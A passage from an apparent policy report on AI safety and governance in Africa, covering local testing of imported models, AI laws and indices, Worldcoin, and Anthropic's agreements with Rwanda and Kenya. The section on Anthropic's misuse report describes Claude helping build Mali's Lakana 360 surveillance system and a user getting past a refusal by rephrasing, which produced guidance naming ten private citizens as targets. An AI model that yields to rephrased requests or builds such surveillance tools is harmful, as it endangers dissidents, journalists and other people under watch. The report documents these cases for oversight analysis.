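Ireri and colleagues compare this with WHO's campaign to eradicate malaria in the 1950s and 1960s, which used much the same methods everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where the money went to spraying and health services were too weak to treat existing cases. The disease was the same there, but people were more exposed to it and less protected.

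Ireri and colleagues also object to what counts as a catastrophe. Anthropic and OpenAI set the threshold at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kenya's economy produces about $130 billion a year, so a disaster could wipe out a full year of Kenyan output without reaching the financial threshold. Ireri and colleagues instead propose 5 per cent of a country's own yearly output, about $6.5 billion for Kenya and $41 million for São Tomé and Príncipe. This seems right, because what matters is whether a country can recover, and Britain could borrow enough to get through $200 billion of damage that would ruin Kenya.

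Ireri and colleagues argue that medicine in Africa works even though doctors there train on research done mostly elsewhere, because the doctors adapt to local patients as they practise. They say an AI system may not adapt unless somebody trains and tests it for that purpose.

A stronger objection is that some results do carry over. GLM-5.2 has the same weights in Nairobi as in Washington, so it is just as ready to write an attack on a web browser. Ireri and colleagues take a similar view of misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. They conclude that African conditions are more likely to expose faults that exist everywhere than to create new ones. The argument is therefore strongest for tests of how a system works among particular people and institutions, and much weaker for tests of what a model can do.

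Paired tests could refute Ireri and colleagues' argument. Researchers could, for example, take ten health chatbots that testers abroad had already scored and try them in Malawian clinics, in Chichewa, with the usual power cuts and staffing. If the chatbots that did best abroad also did best in Malawi, and failed about as often, the foreign tests would have been good enough. The refusal studies are a partial version of this experiment, and on the whole they support the argument, though Gemini 2.0 Flash shows that a model can do well across languages. The claims about electricity and staffing are plausible but much less tested, because they rest mainly on infrastructure figures rather than observed failures of AI systems.

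Their threshold also leaves out most of what could go wrong in a clinic. They count a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people over months, or hundreds within weeks, and would not have happened without AI. A chatbot that caused a few deaths a year in scattered districts would fall below this threshold. The reasoning about tests that don't carry over also applies to such a chatbot.

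### What Anthropic could see and stop in Mali

The remaining layers in the table depend on a provider monitoring its customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published that September, shows how much this monitoring can achieve and what its limits are.

One Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, worked for Mali's state intelligence service. The subscriber used Claude to write the software for Lakana 360, a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and match them against the national biometric register. An AI model inside the system writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters.

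Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records. The component that writes the dossiers dropped the check for that order at the consultant's request. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented that Mali's security services detained and abducted opposition figures, journalists and activists.

Anthropic could see the consultant's work with Claude in enough detail to describe the features above. It closed the account and set up ways to detect similar projects. But the Malian government ran the system on local computers with other AI models, so closing the account stopped the consultant's design work but not the surveillance. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the news site Axios that the company has seen people move to open-source models after its safeguards got in their way (*Governments are turning to Claude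 to automate spying*).

The norm in this case was Mali's own existing rule about court orders. For a time, the only party known to have acted against its removal was a foreign company enforcing its own usage terms. This is uncomfortable both because an American firm was deciding which conduct by an African intelligence service was acceptable and because the firm had no power over the result. A state's oversight capacity is also of little help when the state itself is misusing the technology.

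Anthropic's other cases show why monitoring matters even when a model refuses some requests. Claude refused when two linked Iranian units openly asked for profiles of people and for propaganda, but it did not refuse many of their requests to build surveillance software. In a Chinese case, Claude refused to write a report for controlling dissent, but the user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets. GLM-5.2 similarly refused openly malicious requests and helped with the rest. Refusals depend on how a single request looks. Staff who monitor an account can notice a pattern across a month of requests, but an open-weight model comes with refusals and without such staff.

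The Kenyan case in Anthropic's report is much smaller. One account produced political posts in batches of 50, written to look like ordinary people's opinions. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The same person also advertised shops this way. Anthropic found no evidence that the government was involved, though it thought the posts plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition. The posts circulated only among fake accounts.

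Anthropic found the account through a tip from OpenAI about repeated misuse of OpenAI's service. Providers can warn one another when a user moves from one hosted model to another. Nobody would have received a tip if the user had moved to a downloaded copy of Qwen.

All of this is Anthropic's account of its own work, and the company chose the most notable cases. The account doesn't show how many similar projects the company missed, or how long the Malian consultant worked before anyone noticed.

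### Do open models help local safety work?

Most of the African research on refusals depended on access that open-weight models make easier, although the Mali case is a strong argument against such models. Researchers can test an open-weight model as often as they like without asking its maker, the version doesn't change during a study, and they can train it to behave better. Azime did this with AfriGuard, producing small guardrail models that performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger, and tools for recognising refusals that beat existing ones by 43.9 per cent on average. A foreign provider with a few thousand Amharic-speaking users has little commercial reason to do this work.

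According to an essay from Brookings, a Washington think tank, openness helps outsiders examine and improve models, but African researchers may be able to make only limited use of it. The essay's definition of open access includes paid access to hosted models, so some of its objections don't apply to weights that anyone can download. The maker still decides what to release. Sienka Dounia, an African safety researcher, told the essay's author that companies are often sceptical when he asks for access to their models.

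Lack of computing power is the harder obstacle to overcome. In a survey of data scientists on Zindi, 1 per cent had their own graphics processors, the chips that run large models. Another 4 per cent paid for cloud access, mostly no more than $1,000 a month, which bought about two hours a day on an older chip. The other 95 per cent used ordinary laptops or free online services with tight limits. A graphics processor cost 75 per cent of a year's income per person in Kenya and 22 per cent in South Africa. AI funding in Africa goes mainly to projects in health, farming and education, with little for safety research. The essay suggests that researchers present safety as protection for those projects and offer companies expert testing in African languages in return for access.

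Small guardrail models partly answer the objection about computing, since they need less of it to train and run. They also suit the case imported models handle worst, an ordinary person writing in a language the maker neglected. Openness is a poor defence against someone who means harm, because the same freedom lets a researcher repair a model's refusals and an intelligence service remove them.

For clinics, the balance depends on whether anyone makes the repairs and whether they reach the people who need them. A hosted model's filters, good or bad, apply to every customer automatically, but a research group's better Hausa filter protects patients only in the clinics that install it. A programmer who downloads Qwen for a clinic in Kano doesn't get that filter with the model.

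## Have governments adopted AI rules, and can they enforce them?

If Nigeria's health ministry wanted every clinic with a downloaded model to add a Hausa filter, it would need a law requiring clinics to do so and officials to check that they had. Many governments so far have only a strategy, a document describing what they hope to do with AI. A strategy can promise safe AI without obliging anyone to act, and even a binding law changes little if nobody inspects the clinics.

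### Many strategies, few laws

By September 2025, 73 of 135 countries had a national AI policy or an equivalent, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, a 2026 press release from the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank. Mauritius published Africa's first AI strategy in 2018, and more than a dozen African states have followed, law scholars Yilma and Mutung'u write in allAfrica.

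Declarations are even easier to adopt. The news site iAfrica reports that 52 of Africa's 54 countries signed a declaration on AI in 2025. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, by Samuel Segun and colleagues, notes that the declaration contains little about safety.

Most African AI strategies also lack indicators or a reporting system, according to *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Shehu and Onunwa, 2025). So even the ministry that wrote a strategy may be unable to tell whether anyone is following it. Shehu and Onunwa add that governments often write about ethics in these documents but rarely turn this into binding rules.

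A few countries that import most of their AI have gone further and passed laws.

| Country | Stage | What resembles the European Union's AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | Law in July 2023, detailed regulation in September 2025 | Prohibited uses, and extra duties for high-risk ones |
| Kazakhstan | President signed the law in November 2025, in force since January 2026 | Bans on practices such as social scoring, and levels of risk |
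| Vietnam | National Assembly passed the law in December 2025, in force since March 2026 | High, medium and low risk, with most duties on the high-risk systems |
| Kenya | Draft law, June 2026 | Bans on "unacceptable" risks, and requirements for lower ones |
| Ethiopia | Draft law, June 2026 | The same risk-based approach as Kenya's |

The resemblance is consistent with the Brussels effect, but governments have also added their own provisions. Peru's 2023 law mainly promotes AI for economic and social development, and the detailed rules on risk came two years later. Vietnam requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to have a legal contact point in the country. This is sensible for a country that imports its models, because it gives officials and injured patients someone to write to.

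None of the new laws has much of an enforcement record yet. In Vietnam, health, education and finance systems already running when the law took effect have until September 2027 to comply, so a hospital's older chatbot can lawfully operate for another nine months without meeting the new standard. Transition periods are normal, and the EU has them too, but they delay the first evidence about enforcement.

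Kenya's bill would create an AI Commissioner and an advisory committee. Yilma and Mutung'u worry that such a law depends on a well-funded regulator and on consumers who know their rights. They point out that Africa's first data protection and cybercrime laws also drew directly on European texts, and they suspect this is one reason enforcement is weak. They don't test that explanation, and a lack of money could also weaken enforcement, even of a law that Kenyans had written from scratch.

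### How much of the policy is binding?

The best current figures come from the second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which the Global Center published in July 2026. The Center hired one local expert in each of 135 countries to collect evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. The experts looked for government policies on topics such as children's rights, transparency and safety, and for signs that officials were carrying them out. The Center turned the evidence into a score out of 100.

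The average score was 35. Countries in the Global North averaged 55, those in the Global South 27, and the 39 African countries 22. Since the first edition, the average number of topics a country covers has risen from 2.5 to 4.7 in the South and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the North. Coverage grew proportionally faster in the South, but the gap in topics widened slightly.

Most of the new Southern policies are non-binding. The Center classed 78 per cent of the South's policies this way, compared with 42 per cent of the North's. If those shares apply to the average country, a Southern government has binding rules on about one topic and a Northern government on about six.

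Africa's figures are lower again. Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026), an article on a Moroccan news site, reports that 79.5 per cent of the African indicators (each covering one topic in one country, such as children's rights in Ghana) have no legal framework and 4.68 per cent have a fully binding one. The remaining 16 per cent or so must be strategies, guidelines and partly binding rules. The Center counted 170 cases in which an African country had some policy on a topic, and 21 per cent of those, or about 36 among 39 countries, were legally enforceable.

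The 79.5 per cent figure covers more than safety, and a missing policy on the environmental effects of AI counts as much as a missing policy on security. It doesn't mean that four-fifths of African countries have no AI rules. An AI topic without its own policy can still come under an older law on medicines or consumer protection.

The Center also tried to measure whether existing policies were being implemented. The experts found evidence of this in 55 per cent of cases worldwide and 45 per cent in the Global South. These figures probably overstate enforcement, because the evidence could be a budget, a programme or a consultation. A government that held a public meeting about AI safety might count as implementing its policy even if it had not inspected any AI systems.

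There are other reasons to use the index cautiously. It relies on one expert per country, and experts may judge differently, although the Center says it had the evidence validated. Data collection ended before Kazakhstan and Vietnam passed their laws. National indices in this field also don't agree very well with one another. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) cites a comparison of seven AI-readiness indices that found average correlations of only 33 to 47 per cent.

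Albayaydh and Flechais raise a deeper objection, based on fieldwork on smart-home devices in Jordan. National scores assess institutions but not how many people can use them. Jordan has a data protection law and a cybersecurity strategy, and an assessor who interviewed officials would find credible institutions. But a domestic worker in Amman may not know that the living-room camera sends pictures to a phone she has never seen, or where she could complain. A patient who doesn't know that a chatbot is answering her could easily be in the same position.

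### Safety in particular

Segun and his colleagues found that 11 of 41 African countries (26.8 per cent) were active on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. This figure is older but deals with safety more directly. It comes from the first edition of the same index, which covered November 2021 to November 2023, so the two studies are not independent evidence. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center, is a co-author of Segun's paper.

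A country counted as active if researchers found evidence of government policies, government actions, or work by organisations outside government, so a university project alone was enough. Kenya was the only African country with evidence of all three, and part of its evidence was a digital plan that called for a future AI strategy to ensure safety. So the 26.8 per cent is low even though the test was lenient.

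It is also out of date. South Africa's 2024 policy framework, which has a section on safety and security, came too late to be included. Le360 reports that Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria have recently adopted measures on AI safety. The share of countries with some activity has probably risen, but nobody seems to have recalculated it on the same basis.

### What strategies promise and what leaders talk about

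Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and other statements that ten African states and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also read the strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the African Union. They then rated each government on how strongly it stressed development and how seriously it dealt with safety.

All the strategies placed high emphasis on development, but their attention to safety ranged from high in Nigeria and Morocco to low in Egypt, Senegal, Côte d'Ivoire, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania. The risks that governments discussed were mostly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs, which Iluobe and Selvan call proximate risks. They found little about what they call structural risks, such as the concentration of power in a few companies or advanced systems that pursue aims harmful to people.

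Nine countries appear in both of their tables. Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia rate higher on safety in their strategies than in their leaders' statements. Only South Africa rates lower, and the other four rate the same in both. Ethiopia has the widest gap, with medium to high attention in its strategy and low attention in its speeches. Iluobe and Selvan put a comment by its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, at the head of their essay: "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI".

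Officials, sometimes with foreign advisers, may include safety in their strategies because strategies elsewhere do, while politicians talk about what voters want. This would fit isomorphic mimicry. But the difference could also arise because a strategy has room for a chapter on risk, while a minister opening a data centre has little reason to mention deepfakes.

The sample is small, at about three statements per government. Iluobe and Selvan chose occasions where AI was the main subject, left out some material because of language, and rated the documents by judgement. Even so, the study covers the governments that have been most active on AI. If they give safety modest attention, the rest of the continent probably gives it less.

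### Nigeria's ranking and its lawyers

Nigeria is the best place to compare an index score with opinions from inside the country. TechCabal reports that it rose from 80th in the first edition of the index to 38th in the second. With 45.93 points, it now leads Africa. Its strategy includes a formal framework for assessing risks. *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress*, by the Nigerian press freedom group Media Rights Agenda, notes that the index report still calls for much more accountability.

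Nigerian lawyers were much less impressed. Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026), in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, surveyed them online with open-ended questions between February and June 2024. They invited a WhatsApp group of about 400 lawyers who had qualified between 2005 and 2007, and 27 replied. In December 2024 the researchers also held a discussion with seven lawyers in finance, insurance, financial technology and multinational companies.

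The lawyers worried most about leaked data, biased systems, and regulators who don't know how AI works. "You cannot regulate what you do not understand," one wrote. They expected agencies to leave AI rules unused, as they said agencies had done with complex environmental and intellectual property laws. Several wanted Nigeria to adapt foreign rules to local conditions and to start with less sensitive uses of AI.

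Two remarks from the discussion show how safety norms reach companies when the state has no AI law. One lawyer's multinational employer had an AI policy from its foreign parent company, but nobody had adapted it to Nigeria. Another lawyer worked for a financial technology firm that depended heavily on AI but had no AI policy.

This is weak evidence about Nigeria as a whole. About 7 per cent of those invited replied, and people with strong views on AI were probably more likely to reply. Nearly all the participants were experienced lawyers in cities, and none spoke for a regulator. The paper also attributes some remarks to one participant in the text and to a different participant in a table. The lawyers answered in 2024, so they couldn't comment on anything Nigeria has done since.

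Still, the index and the lawyers can both be right, because the index gives credit for policies and the lawyers were talking about enforcement. There is also some enforcement. Okoro and colleagues mention that Nigeria's data protection agency fined a large bank hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2024. That agency has its own law, a register of the companies it oversees and the power to fine them, whereas the AI strategy imposes no legal duties.

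### Bodies that could test a model

An inspector with legal powers also needs someone who can tell whether an AI system is safe. Rich countries have set up AI safety institutes to judge this. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was founded in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 (*Mission Statement*, 2024), and Kenya was a founding member.

Kenya joined the international network of AI safety institutes partly because of American diplomacy. Italy and Germany had signed an earlier statement and might have joined, but in September 2024 the US secretaries of commerce and state announced that Kenya would be the final member, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The other nine members had each created a dedicated institute. Kenya sent Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, according to KBC's *Kenya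 Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. The founding statement describes the members as institutes and "government mandated offices", which is broad enough to include an envoy's office.

In December 2025 the British government announced that Britain would coordinate the network, which had dropped "safety" from its name to become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members publish shared advice on how to test models (UK AISI, 2026). Kenya benefits from membership because its officials can help write that advice, learn from people who run tests, and ask that the tests include Swahili. But if a hospital in Kisumu asked the government to test its chatbot, membership wouldn't provide a laboratory to do it.

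In September 2026, Thigo said Kenya was working with countries including Australia and the United Kingdom on an AI safety declaration with a particular focus on children, according to Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026).

Eswatini, a kingdom of a little over a million people, has started instead with its national standards authority. On 27 October 2026 the authority and the company AICE Africa launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane. The partners say they want Africa to depend less on outsiders to evaluate the AI it uses. They plan a laboratory that would test systems against international standards while allowing for African languages, data and infrastructure.

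According to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026), the centre's testing laboratory is still a proposal, and the centre cannot issue certificates until it has validated test methods, qualified staff and accreditation. It will first modernise the standards authority that hosts it, partly by building an AI platform to handle the authority's certification and inspection paperwork. Training for outside professionals will come later. This order is defensible, since an authority that has run an AI system will know better what can go wrong with one.

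The centre intends to use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The standard is useful for checking that a company assigns responsibility and keeps records. But the certificate covers a company's management, not its products, so a well-managed company can still sell a chatbot that gets doses wrong in siSwati. The factory certificate that Gambian importers relied on had the same weakness.

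Researchers are building something similar outside government. The Global Center on AI Governance and the University of Cape Town have a multi-year grant, backed by Canadian and British public money, to set up an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, according to the center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). A university hub can publish test results and train people, but it can't order anyone to switch off a system, and its work could end with the grant. Segun and his colleagues want a permanent African AI safety institute that would test locally developed models, have access to powerful computers and feed its findings to national regulators.

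### Kenya and the iris scanners

Governments already have laws that cover part of what AI does, especially laws on personal data. Between 35 and about 45 African countries have a data protection law, depending on the source and date of the count. Kenya's action against Worldcoin shows what such a law can achieve.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded Worldcoin. The project scans people's irises with a metal sphere called an Orb and gives each person a digital identity meant to prove online that they are human and not an AI. In Kenya, people who agreed to a scan received cryptocurrency tokens worth about KSh 7,000 (roughly $50). Large crowds queued in Nairobi, and some 350,000 Kenyans signed up.

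The events took two years:

- In May 2023 Kenya's data protection commissioner told Tools for Humanity, the company behind Worldcoin, to stop collecting iris scans. The scanning continued.
- On 2 August 2023, just over a week after Worldcoin's worldwide launch, the interior ministry suspended its activities in Kenya.
- In September 2023 a parliamentary committee recommended shutting it down.
- In June 2024 the police closed their investigation without charges.
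- On 5 May 2025 the High Court ruled, in a case brought by the Katiba Institute and other civil society groups, that the company had broken the Data Protection Act of 2019. It ordered the company to delete the biometric data within seven days, under the commissioner's supervision.

The court found that the company had not carried out the data protection assessment that the law requires, and that consent obtained in exchange for cryptocurrency was invalid. General rules on personal data, a regulator with a mandate, and an organisation willing to sue were enough for the judges to reach both findings without an AI law.

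The case also shows how much enforcement depends on circumstances. The commissioner's instruction failed, and the scans stopped only when a ministry backed by police stepped in. The police then dropped the matter, and the final order came from a lawsuit by private groups. A country without such groups, or without independent judges, might have ended up with only a suspension. By the time of the order, the company had held the data for nearly two years, and deleting images can't remove what an organisation has already learned from them.

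Worldcoin was also easy to find, because its staff and Orbs were in the country and television showed the queues. A hosted chatbot that mishandled patients' messages would draw no queues, so the same commissioner might not hear about it. The Data Protection Act deals with how a company collects and uses personal information, so it would do little about a chatbot that protected privacy but recommended the wrong medicine.

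Kenyan judges had used privacy law in a similar way before. The High Court suspended Huduma Namba, the government's own biometric identity scheme, over privacy rights and the risk of discrimination against some ethnic groups. Okoro and colleagues note that the government had begun the scheme before adopting strong data protection law.

### Is safety a luxury?

Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian banker and philanthropist, has argued that Africa shouldn't be talking about AI while many Africans lack electricity. A more careful argument is that safety is a luxury that poor states can rationally postpone until they are richer.

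That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because attention to safety follows income only roughly. The North's average score is 55 and the South's is 27, but there are large exceptions. The Kyrgyz Republic scores 51.64 on the index, ahead of South Korea at 47.69 and Singapore at 45.21, although South Koreans are more than ten times as rich. Brazil and Chile both score above 60, ahead of the United States at 53.34. Among the African strategies that Iluobe and Selvan rated, Ethiopia's and Rwanda's give more attention to safety than Egypt's, though Egyptians are richer on average.

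These exceptions are mostly evidence about written rules. Kyrgyzstan's parliament can pass a good law with some drafting and a few weeks of debate. But a poor state may be unable to afford the staff to enforce it, and the scores are a poor guide to whether it can. So the luxury argument explains weak enforcement better than it explains missing laws.

The Center's African figures suggest that governments' choices, as well as money, affect which AI policies are carried out. Officials had implemented 65.52 per cent of the policies on labour and skills, but only 20.45 per cent of those on ethics and sustainability. According to Le360, the index report attributes differences between countries to administrative, technical and financial capacity rather than ambition. But capacity can't easily explain why the same governments implement labour and skills policies at about three times the rate of ethics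 and sustainability policies. Part of the answer may be that training courses are simple to organise and easy to document, but they are also popular and fit the message that AI brings jobs.

Politicians' own interests probably play a part too. Iluobe and Selvan observe that deepfakes and disinformation get attention partly because politicians are among the victims. Rules on surveillance would restrict the state. The Global Center on AI Governance found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 of the 135 countries, and only 18 per cent of countries require public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use. A government that uses facial recognition to watch its opponents has a reason other than poverty to put off such rules.

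The luxury argument also depends on delay doing little harm. But harm is already happening, and Iluobe and Selvan point to lock-in, the difficulty of changing terms once a country has built its services around particular suppliers and contracts. Kenya's loan apps show how much harm a delay can do, since millions of borrowers had fallen behind on repayments before the rules arrived.

Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan go further and argue that safety supports development, so poor states don't have to choose between them. Their main example, M-Pesa, supports this less than it seems to, because most early customers didn't know about the safeguards. A better example is Huduma Namba, an identity system that a government in a hurry to modernise launched without adequate protection for the people in it. A court made the government stop, so doing the legal work first would probably have been quicker.

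The argument is strongest where making a product safer also makes it more useful. A Nigerian lawyer in the discussion group said that fraud detection tools sometimes blocked honest payments because nobody had adjusted them to local habits. Okoro and colleagues also cite a cancer care platform whose experience showed that models built on Western data do badly with African patients until they are retrained on local data. Local testing protects people and makes these products work, so a ministry of finance and a consumer group should both want it.

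The claim is weakest when applied to regulation in general. Nigeria kept phone companies out of mobile money for safety reasons, and this delayed by years a service that poor people needed. Complying with the EU's AI Act could cost the provider of a high-risk system up to €400,000, according to iAfrica, and few start-ups in Nairobi could pay that. Le360 reports that investors favour countries with clear AI rules. That may be true, but it gives no figures separating the effect of the rules from that of better courts and electricity.

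Whether a poor state should adopt a safety practice now or wait therefore depends on the practice. It could reasonably put off creating a licensing authority that reviews every AI product. Checking a health chatbot takes far fewer resources. If a nurse spends three minutes on each of fifty test replies a month, the work takes two and a half hours, and a hundred clinics that use the same version in the same language can share the results. Almost every country could afford this, though it may lack an official responsible for assigning the work.

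## What happened where imported AI was put to work?

Governments and clinics that use imported AI have had to decide who tests the system, who monitors it in use, who can stop it and who answers for harm, or leave some of these questions open. The questions match the four abilities that make up oversight capacity, but the answer to any of them may be a company or a clinic instead of the state. Some of the best-documented cases are in East Africa, including government agreements with Anthropic, a chain of clinics that uses an OpenAI model, two language models that local organisations built on foreign weights, and police camera networks from China.

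### Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic

On 17 February 2026 Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, the company's first with an African government to cover several sectors. Anthropic will support the health ministry's work on cervical cancer, malaria and deaths in childbirth. Government programmers get Claude and Claude Code, a tool that writes software, along with training and usage credit. The memorandum also covers an education programme from November 2025, which included 2,000 Claude subscriptions for Rwandan educators and Chidi, a Claude-based study assistant available in eight African countries.

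The memorandum of understanding between Anthropic and Rwanda's government records what they intend to do, but it is non-binding, according to Sofi (2026) in *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda’s Government. But Who is Accountable?* In March, Harris (2026) reported in *Is Anthropic building Rwanda’s AI future — or its dependence?* that the details had not been shared, so outsiders have had to rely on the announcements. Anthropic promises "responsible deployment" and local autonomy. Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation promises strong country ownership in *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*. Neither announcement names anyone who will test Claude in Kinyarwanda, check its answers in a clinic or take a complaint from a patient.

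Officials told The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, that the ICT ministry would coordinate deployment and make sure every application followed national data protection rules. The agreement has no fixed numerical targets. Elizabeth Kelly, who runs Anthropic's programme for socially useful projects, said the company would develop specific uses with government teams and measure success against Rwanda's own development goals.

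The ICT ministry is therefore responsible both for spreading AI and for seeing that it is used properly. Telecom reformers created separate regulators to avoid a similar conflict. Rwanda's ministry doesn't own Anthropic, but it has announced the partnership as a milestone, which gives it a reason to delay reporting problems. Rwanda's AI policy does set a safety norm. As Harris points out, it requires organisations that process personal data to verify regularly that their safety and security measures work. However, the announcements don't mention who will ask to see the results.

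Finding people to do the testing may be easier than it looks. In allAfrica's *From Policy to People* (2026), Carl Mabuka describes looking for someone in Kigali who could fine-tune a language model to sound natural in Kinyarwanda. He could name only two people, both fully booked for the year. But he may not know everyone qualified, and a nurse can write test questions in Kinyarwanda without knowing how to train a model.

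### Who is accountable in Rwanda?

Sofi, a policy researcher at Virginia Tech, argues that the memorandum, though non-binding, has binding effects. Government programmers are learning to build with Anthropic's tools, and the health ministry is designing its work around the company's model. Each decision may be sensible, but together they make Anthropic hard to replace. If it retires a model, raises its prices or changes how it handles data, it is unclear who would have standing to object. No parliamentary committee, international body or citizens' group reviewed the memorandum before it was signed, because no rule anywhere requires such a review.

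He compares this with drug trials, where a review board protects the patients, who are not party to the contract between the drug company and the health ministry. He also points to Huawei, which built about 70 per cent of Africa's 4G networks through commercial deals that some governments now find too expensive to undo. He thinks Rwanda is making a calculated bet on attracting technology partners early, and that AI companies normally deal with governments through agreements like this one.

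The worry about dependence is stronger for some parts of the agreement than for others. A program that a civil servant writes with Claude Code is ordinary software, and it would keep running if Rwanda lost access to Claude. A triage tool that sends each patient's symptoms to Claude would stop working at once. Rwanda also has another American partner through Horizon1000, a $50 million health programme from OpenAI and the Gates Foundation, of which it is the first member country. The comparison with a review board is more convincing than the worry about dependence because it doesn't require predicting Anthropic's behaviour. Patients have an interest in how a health tool works, and nobody at the signing represented them.

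Harris's interviewees disagreed about whether the deal would build local skills. Ayantola Alayande of the Global Center on AI Governance said the deal was about adoption and called it "a nice way to put market capture". Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, saw it as a positive step that would give Rwandan teachers some of the latest models, but warned Rwanda to make sure Anthropic didn't misuse its data. They may both be right, since a teacher can benefit from Claude this year while the ministry becomes less able to change supplier.

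At the end of November 2026, the education programme's partners reported on its first year themselves, as the title of iAfrica's *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Report First-Year Results of AI Learning Partnership* (2026) indicates. ALX is the training company that runs the programme with Anthropic and Rwanda. The partners' own account is weaker evidence than an outside evaluation would be, for the same reason that Safaricom's overnight "audit" of M-Pesa was poor evidence.

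Anthropic's memorandum with Australia, unlike its one with Rwanda, centres on working with the country's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic says it will share findings about new capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety evaluations. Rwanda had no such institute to name. Having an institute doesn't guarantee access, though, because testing under agreements like these continues only as long as the company is willing. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

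Governments can write enforceable requirements into the contract when they buy a system. Harris mentions a lawsuit that a foreign contractor, European Dynamics, brought against Nigeria over a digital infrastructure project. Nigeria won after arguing that, under its contract, the system counted as delivered only once it had passed a user acceptance test. Such a clause gives a poor state a way to test a system and a remedy if it fails, without requiring an AI law.

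### Kenya's declaration

Kenya approached Anthropic a few months after Rwanda had signed. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, met the company's leaders in Silicon Valley in July 2026. Afterwards he spoke of a different model for working with AI companies that included "safety by design", as Lusige (2026) reported in *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation*. The participants agreed that partners should define the problem before deploying the technology.

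Kenya and Anthropic signed a joint declaration in New York on 22 September. The fullest account is Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026). The declaration covers skills, research, public services, uses in health and education, and "AI safety and evaluation". Kenyan law will govern any government data that future programmes use, and the state keeps its authority over that data. Ministries and agencies can make their own arrangements with Anthropic under the declaration.

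On paper, Kenya's declaration with Anthropic is better than what Rwanda has announced because it names evaluation as a subject, but it binds the parties to little. Kenya's data protection law would have applied to Kenyans' data without the clause, although Anthropic's signature on the principle may help an official in a later negotiation. Any duty to test a system in Swahili, report faults or compensate a patient would have to come from the later arrangements. Diarra (2026) reports in *Kenya AI Public Administration Deals Signed In New York, No Money Yet* that neither this declaration nor another cooperation document signed the day before has money attached.

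The Office of the Prime Cabinet Secretary and the foreign ministry will guide the cooperation. Both are suited to diplomacy, but a clinic with a faulty chatbot would not contact either. The relevant powers belong to the data protection commissioner's office, which had already acted against Worldcoin.

Immaculate Kassait was leaving that office after six years when she spoke about its work in November 2026. According to allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026), she called some negotiations with multinational companies "lopsided", because a country that relies on other countries' infrastructure has little to bargain with. When her office was new, institutions that received its letters would ask, "Who are you?" It has since issued guidance on AI, but she said Kenya still needed legal reforms to help the office pursue companies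 abroad.

In *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech*, Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026) found at least 12 publicly documented engagements between the Kenyan state and technology companies since 2023, but the agreements and oversight behind many of them are largely hidden. They begin with a dispute that bears on who is responsible for harm. In May 2022 Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook content moderator, sued Meta and its contractor Sama in Kenya over working conditions, and another 43 moderators later brought a case. Sama took the matter to the president. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a company based abroad, and Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in 2024. It therefore took more than two years just to establish that Kenyans can sue a foreign technology company in Kenya.

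Kenyan courts can also stop a government agreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says Kenya actively champions control over its own data and treats that data as a strategic national asset. In December 2025 the High Court suspended the data-sharing part of a health agreement with the United States after a consumer group objected. A judge could also suspend a programme under the Anthropic declaration if someone outside government learned enough about it to sue.

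### Penda Health's AI Consult

Penda Health runs a chain of low-cost primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has less training than a doctor. Penda built AI Consult, a tool in its electronic patient records that uses OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes as the clinician writes them. The tool shows a green mark if it finds nothing wrong, a yellow one for optional advice, and a red one for a possible serious error, which the clinician has to look at before going on. The clinician still makes the decision, and patients never talk to the model.

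Penda and OpenAI published a study of AI Consult in July 2025. It compared 20,859 visits in which the clinician had the tool with 18,990 in which the clinician did not, at 15 clinics over several months of that year. A panel of 108 independent doctors then read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits and marked the errors.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult |
|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% |
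| Ordering tests | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% |

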